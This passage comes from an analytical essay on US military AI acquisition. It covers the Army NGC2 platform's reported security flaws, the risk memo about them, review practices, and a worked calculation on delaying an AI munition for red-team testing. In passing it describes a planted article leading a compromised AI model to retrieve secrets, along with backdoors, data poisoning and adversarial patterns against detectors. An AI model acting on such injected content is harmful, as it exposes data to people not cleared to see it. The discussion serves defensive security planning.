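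The comparison with nuclear power is limited because people living near a power station are usually safe if it opens a year late, whereas soldiers waiting for a weapon are already in danger. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to approve a detector merely because it makes fewer mistakes than a tired gunner. But a commander choosing between the munition and unguided artillery still needs to compare the two.

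Their paper is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how much race pressure has lowered any threshold. The later January 2026 memo fits the argument well, since Hegseth declared one risk greater than another without saying how much of either was acceptable. The practical lesson is that someone other than the developer should set the threshold before a program falls behind schedule.

### NGC2 and the "very high risk" memo

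Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new command platform. It combines radios, computers, shared data storage and many applications, some of which use AI, so that commanders can see the battlefield and direct forces from one system. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million agreement with a team led by the defence company Anduril to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division within 11 months. Army officials said the award would deliver capability "at the speed of relevance" (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025).

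Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the award. By then, the Army had found serious problems. In a memo dated 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote that the Army had to treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, carrying a Reuters report, quotes his summary: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

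| Flaw in the memo | What could follow | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance | One dishonest user or stolen account exposes everything | Access according to clearance and task |
| No log of users' actions | Nobody can tell what an intruder read or changed | Records that users can't alter |
| Outside companies' applications ran without an Army security assessment | A supplier's flaw gives an enemy a way into the platform | A review before each application enters |
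| One application had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others had over 200 each that still needed assessment | An enemy may find a way in before the Army does | Repair or remove the worst first |

The counts in the last row may overstate the risk, because scanners often report flaws that nobody can exploit in practice. Somebody still has to check each finding, and at 15 minutes each, 600 findings would take one person 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

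Chiulli also criticised the process for "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. The first claim is plausible, since prototypes change every week. Palantir, which supplies part of the data system, said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Both that statement and the memo can be true, because a system can let every user see everything even if one of its components is secure.

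The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, said that a streamlined process had let his staff find the flaws quickly and "put mitigations in place". The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further than his statement, because a mitigation reduces a risk but may leave the flaw in place. The claim that the problems were solved also came from the organisations that had to solve them.

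The Army's best defence is that, according to dev.ua, the flaws came to light before its planned test of NGC2 with a whole division. An official with the authority to call the system dangerous did so while it was still a prototype, when a review is most useful.

### What ordinary flaws imply

None of the reported flaws depended on a trained model. An enemy could have exploited them with a stolen account, without poisoning data or painting a pattern on a truck to fool a detector. This is mostly good news for a program with little time, because engineers have known for decades how to restrict access and keep logs, while nobody knows how to make a detector resist every such pattern. A team in a hurry should therefore start with ordinary security work such as access controls and logging.

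The Pentagon had already ordered much of it. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in 2025 that every system in the department had to connect to a central identity service by the last quarter of fiscal year 2026. NGC2 was a new system with no old software to convert, so it could have met that requirement from the start.

Ordinary security flaws become more dangerous when a platform includes AI. If the example brigade's assistant ran on a platform where every account can open everything, a planted article could cause the assistant to retrieve secrets that its user should never see. Without logs, the brigade couldn't trace the damage. Access restrictions and logs, the two controls that Chiulli found missing, are also needed to limit what a compromised model can do.

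The memo is weak evidence about flaws in the AI itself. The reported findings don't show whether anyone tested the models for backdoors or prompt injection. A reviewer who finds basic security flaws may not get as far as testing the models.

### From two divisions to the whole Army

The Army then tested NGC2 almost every month. In December 2025, Congress was considering whether to withhold half of the program's development money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026 praised progress in all parts of NGC2 but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events. The review was still unfinished five months after Chiulli's memo.

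GAO also notes that the Army rated the prototypes from Anduril and a second team, led by Lockheed Martin, as low technical risk. The Army considered Anduril's prototype an extension of earlier work with more vehicles, so it expected the technology to work. The low rating doesn't contradict "very high risk", because a system can work as intended and still let an intruder use it.

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, the shared store of information that all of NGC2's applications draw on. The decision falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. As with identical detectors, sharing a common layer lets one repair help every unit but also means that a serious flaw can expose them all.

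About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. By then the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. According to officials cited in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the platform. The Army had also turned away vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. These measures address the memo's complaint about unassessed applications.

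During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This shows that the quarantine works, but not that it would catch a careful intruder, who would try to look normal. An enemy might also provoke a quarantine to make soldiers lose their digital maps during a battle. Some soldiers at the exercise kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets, and those maps would also help if a quarantine disabled the digital ones.

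Security measures also have to be usable in combat. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Users in that position tend to leave devices unlocked or share a login, which defeats access control and logging. Commanders got the vendors to replace the repeated passwords with a single login, with further controls in the background.

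The exercise also revealed that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). On 29 July, the Army nevertheless announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year. Some components may not go forward. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

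Public evidence supports the claim that NGC2 is more secure than it was in September 2025, but doesn't show how secure it is. The officials who spoke about scans and quarantine gave no results from red-team attempts to get past them, or from tests of whether users can open data above their clearance. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, though GAO found that it had no detailed schedule or full cost estimate. Each added division means more tablets that an enemy could steal. The Army could therefore require a new test attack by an independent team before each major expansion, and publish at least whether the team got in.

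### How security work can keep pace

Forty applications that are each updated every two weeks produce 20 new versions a week. If each version takes one reviewer two days, the Army would need eight full-time reviewers. Each new application adds to the load, so a force that wants frequent updates has to change how it reviews them.

With **pre-approved infrastructure**, security staff examine the servers, login system and logging service once, and each new application can inherit the protections these provide. But the platform in NGC2's first prototype lacked working access control, so its applications could inherit little protection.

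**Reusable evidence** lets one organisation accept another's security assessment instead of repeating it. The January 2026 memo calls for this practice, which it names "reciprocity". If the air force has already examined the example munition's radio, the army can use the results, provided the radio has the same hardware and software version. The results become misleading if the army uses the radio differently, for example by connecting it to a network that the air force never considered.

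**Automated checks** can scan every new version for known flaws, confirm signatures and rerun a fixed set of tests within hours. The 4th Infantry Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that taking a finished NGC2 apart for scanning "would take forever". But automated scans would miss a backdoor in the munition's detector.

Under **continuous authorization**, the authorizing official approves the team's way of building, checking and monitoring its software instead of approving each version separately. The team may then release new versions that pass the agreed checks, while the official watches the results and can withdraw permission at any time. This removes the queue for approval. If the ground station's software changes weekly and each separate approval takes three weeks, three versions will always be waiting, including any urgent repairs.

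Weekly releases suit the ground station better than the detector, because engineers can't review the detector's new weights line by line. The force could allow weekly releases for the ground station and still require test flights and a separate decision for new detector weights.

The Pentagon is trying to apply these ideas more widely. Its Software Fast Track, launched in 2025, is meant to speed up approval by getting better security evidence from suppliers, including lists of software components. The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, the five-phase replacement for the Pentagon's older framework, also relies on automation, inherited protections and reused evidence. Faster approvals alone wouldn't show that either one works, so the Pentagon should also count the serious flaws that appear after approval and compare that number with the number under the old process.

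Ukraine's shorter purchasing times show that a country at war can buy quickly, but not how secure its purchases are. Russia may have left the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone unencrypted to save time. But encrypting a small computer's storage takes far less time than developing a drone, so skipping that step probably saved very little time.

### Six more weeks or none

A simple calculation, shown here with invented numbers, can help a commander decide whether to wait. Having one munition available for one week counts as one point of benefit. The developer asks for six more weeks so that a red team can attack the detector and engineers can retrain it to resist the attacks the team finds. Waiting therefore loses six points per munition.

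The benefit of the extra work depends on whether the enemy recovers a munition to study. As before, each launch gives him a 1 percent chance of recovering one in working order, and the force will eventually launch them all. If he recovers one, he has a 50 percent chance of finding a way to exploit the detector as it is now, and a 20 percent chance after the extra work. A successful exploit subtracts 25 points per munition: 12 for the weeks the fleet can't fly while engineers repair the detector, and 13 for the harm from mistaken attacks.

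Waiting is worthwhile if

c × (0.50 − 0.20) × 25 > 6

where c is the chance that the enemy recovers at least one working munition.

| | 20 munitions | 1,000 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting six weeks | 120 points | 6,000 points |
| Chance that the enemy recovers a working munition | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Loss if he finds an exploit | 500 points | 25,000 points |
| Expected loss that the extra work prevents | 27 points | 7,500 points |
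| Better choice | Field now | Wait |

Delaying the larger fleet makes sense because 1,000 launches make it almost certain that the enemy will get a working copy of the detector the whole fleet shares. The higher stakes alone wouldn't justify a delay, since the harm from waiting grows fiftyfold along with the possible loss.

The result for 1,000 munitions is close. If the work took eight weeks, waiting would lose 8,000 points and the force should field the fleet at once. The weekly benefit matters just as much. In peacetime, an available munition might be worth a tenth of a point a week for training and deterrence, so a six-week delay would lose only 600 points. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which here means using the wartime benefit even in peacetime.

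A developer who wants to deliver can make the calculation favour fielding by raising the estimated weekly benefit or lowering the estimated chance of an exploit. The force should therefore ask someone without a stake in the schedule to estimate both, and check whether the decision would be the same with less favourable numbers.

Khlaaf and West would also object to counting dead civilians and idle munitions as points in the same total. That objection is sound for minimum standards. A weapon that can't distinguish buses from armoured vehicles shouldn't become acceptable because troops need it badly. The calculation is useful only for choosing among options that already meet the legal requirements and the force's own safety threshold.

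The force could have both fleets by fielding 20 munitions now and finishing the security work while the factory builds the other 980. If production takes six weeks anyway, the security work adds no delay. The main danger is that the enemy captures one of the first 20 and gets a head start on studying the detector that the whole fleet will use. The force could reduce that danger by flying those 20 only where wreckage would fall on its own side.

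### Which checks can wait

A check can wait if the force can still repair the flaw after fielding and can limit the harm until then. It can't wait if the protection has to be in the hardware, if the evidence will disappear, or if the force needs the protection to notice that something has gone wrong. Applied to the example fleet, these tests give different answers for a small first batch and for the whole fleet:

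| Check | First 20, with an operator approving each attack | All 1,000, able to attack without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Before use | Before use, covering attacks without a link |
| Signature checks in the hardware | Before use | Before use |
| Records of images and base model | Before use | Before use |
| Access control and logs on the ground station | Before use | Before use |
| Separate datalink keys | Can wait, if the other 980 get different keys | Before use |
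| Red team looking for false targets | Can wait | Before use |
| Tests at night and in snow | Can wait, if commanders forbid such flights | Before any such flight |
| Second detector from another supplier | Can wait | Can wait, but makes a shared failure less likely |

Developers need to keep the records during development, which takes minutes a day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. After a year, the data vendor may have closed and the engineer who chose the images may have left.

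Using the same key in every munition is a reasonable shortcut for a small batch but a bad one for a large fleet. One stolen key exposes 19 other munitions in the first batch, but 999 in the full fleet. The munitions must be able to accept new keys from the start, or the force can't switch to separate keys later.

The false-target tests can wait only if the operator really checks each attack. One person watching one munition's video can probably recognise a bus. If the force later gives each operator ten munitions, it has removed the protection that justified the delay, so it should treat the change as a new decision.

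Temporary permissions tend to become permanent because troops come to depend on a system and nobody wants to take it away. The authorization for the first 20 should therefore expire after a fixed period, say 90 days, and limit the number of munitions, the area and the type of attack. If the deferred checks aren't finished by then, the force has to stop flying or have a senior official renew the authorization and give reasons. If a program asks for a third extension, its managers probably never planned to do the checks.

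One named person should be accountable for the remaining risk. Hegseth's strategy makes a good start by giving each leading project a single accountable leader, but those leaders report on speed, so they shouldn't decide alone whether a shortcut is safe. For the example fleet, the commander who wants the munitions could sign for the military need, and an authorizing official outside his chain of command could sign for the security risk. Either could refuse, and if a munition hit a bus, both would be on record as having approved its use.
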